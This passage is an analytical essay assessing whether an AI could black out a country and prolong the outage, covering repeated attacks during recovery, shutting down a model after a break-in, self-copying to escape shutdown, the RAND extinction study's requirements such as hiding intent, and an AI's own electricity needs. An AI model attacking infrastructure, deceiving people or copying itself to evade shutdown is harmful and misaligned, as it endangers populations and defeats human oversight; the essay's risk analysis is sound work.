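AI can help defenders too. AISI reports that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding software flaws, and a company that finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it. Power companies are unlikely to benefit quickly, because their equipment stays in service for decades and they often cannot stop it to install an update without interrupting supply. For some years, attackers could therefore gain more from AI than power companies do, even if software companies become safer.

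An AI could therefore plausibly black out a whole country, although no attacker has come close to doing so. The Spanish blackout was also nationwide, but it was over by the next morning.

### Whether AI could make an outage longer

People who fear a lasting collapse argue that an AI would keep attacking after the first blow. It could wait for operators to restore service and then attack again, for months if necessary, and it could disrupt the recovery more persistently than the attackers in Ukraine did. In one model, a cyberattack that damaged the American grid for only weeks or months probably left enough calories for everyone, so an attacker trying to cause famine would have to prevent recovery for much longer.

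Disconnecting computers and running the system by hand is a strong defence against repeated attacks, because an AI that acts only through networks can then do little. The blackout itself would have a similar effect. The German parliament's researchers expected the public to lose telephone and internet service within days, and an AI would lose its connections to most of the machines it had broken into at about the same time. Those connections would return with the power unless operators kept them closed, so an AI that persisted would be most dangerous when the country was half repaired and companies were rushing to get back to normal.

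Physical damage lasts longer than damage to software, but Ukraine's repair crews have restored much of the supply between missile and drone attacks. An AI that commanded weapons or recruited people to fight for it might do as much damage as Russia has, or more. But it would then be waging a war, and the original claim was that an AI would not have to wage one.

People could also try to switch the AI off. OpenAI did this with one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It worked because OpenAI controlled the machines, but the company noticed a week late. A model able to copy itself elsewhere could do so in that time. Governments would then have to find the copies and agree to shut down data centres in several countries.

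The claim that an AI could deliberately obstruct repairs has the least evidence for or against it of any part of the argument. No one has published a test in which a model tries to keep a service down while trained operators work to restore it. Operators have generally restored service after attacks by people, but those attackers were small teams that left after one attack.

### The RAND study and the AI's own electricity

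RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering used deliberately to heat the climate.

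They concluded that a nuclear war started by an AI would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though they thought either would be immensely hard to carry out and could not happen by accident. The main obstacle to extinction by pathogens was that some communities would isolate themselves.

The team did not study infrastructure collapse separately because it was interested only in human extinction. Its findings therefore do not show whether an AI could kill millions of people, or even most people, by cutting off power and water, although they are sometimes quoted as general reassurance.

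Vermeer's study lists four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without people to support it. The last is necessary because killing everyone would take further action after society had started to collapse.

Cutting off the world's electricity would make it much harder for an AI to keep itself running. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts from diesel generators would burn more than 600,000 litres of fuel a day, nearly a third of what trains would need to carry a minimum diet to every American. Even an AI that wanted to survive might cause such a blackout if it misjudged how far the failure would spread. An AI with its own power supply would also need spare parts, and machines or people to do the maintenance.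 A few copies on a few servers would need only tens of kilowatts, which solar panels and batteries can supply, but so few copies could do much less.

An AI could also cut off power to one country while running in another. A data centre in Norway would keep working through a blackout confined to the United States, so an AI's need for power gives it little reason to spare any single country. That need gives it the most reason to avoid a worldwide collapse, the only kind that could kill most of humanity.
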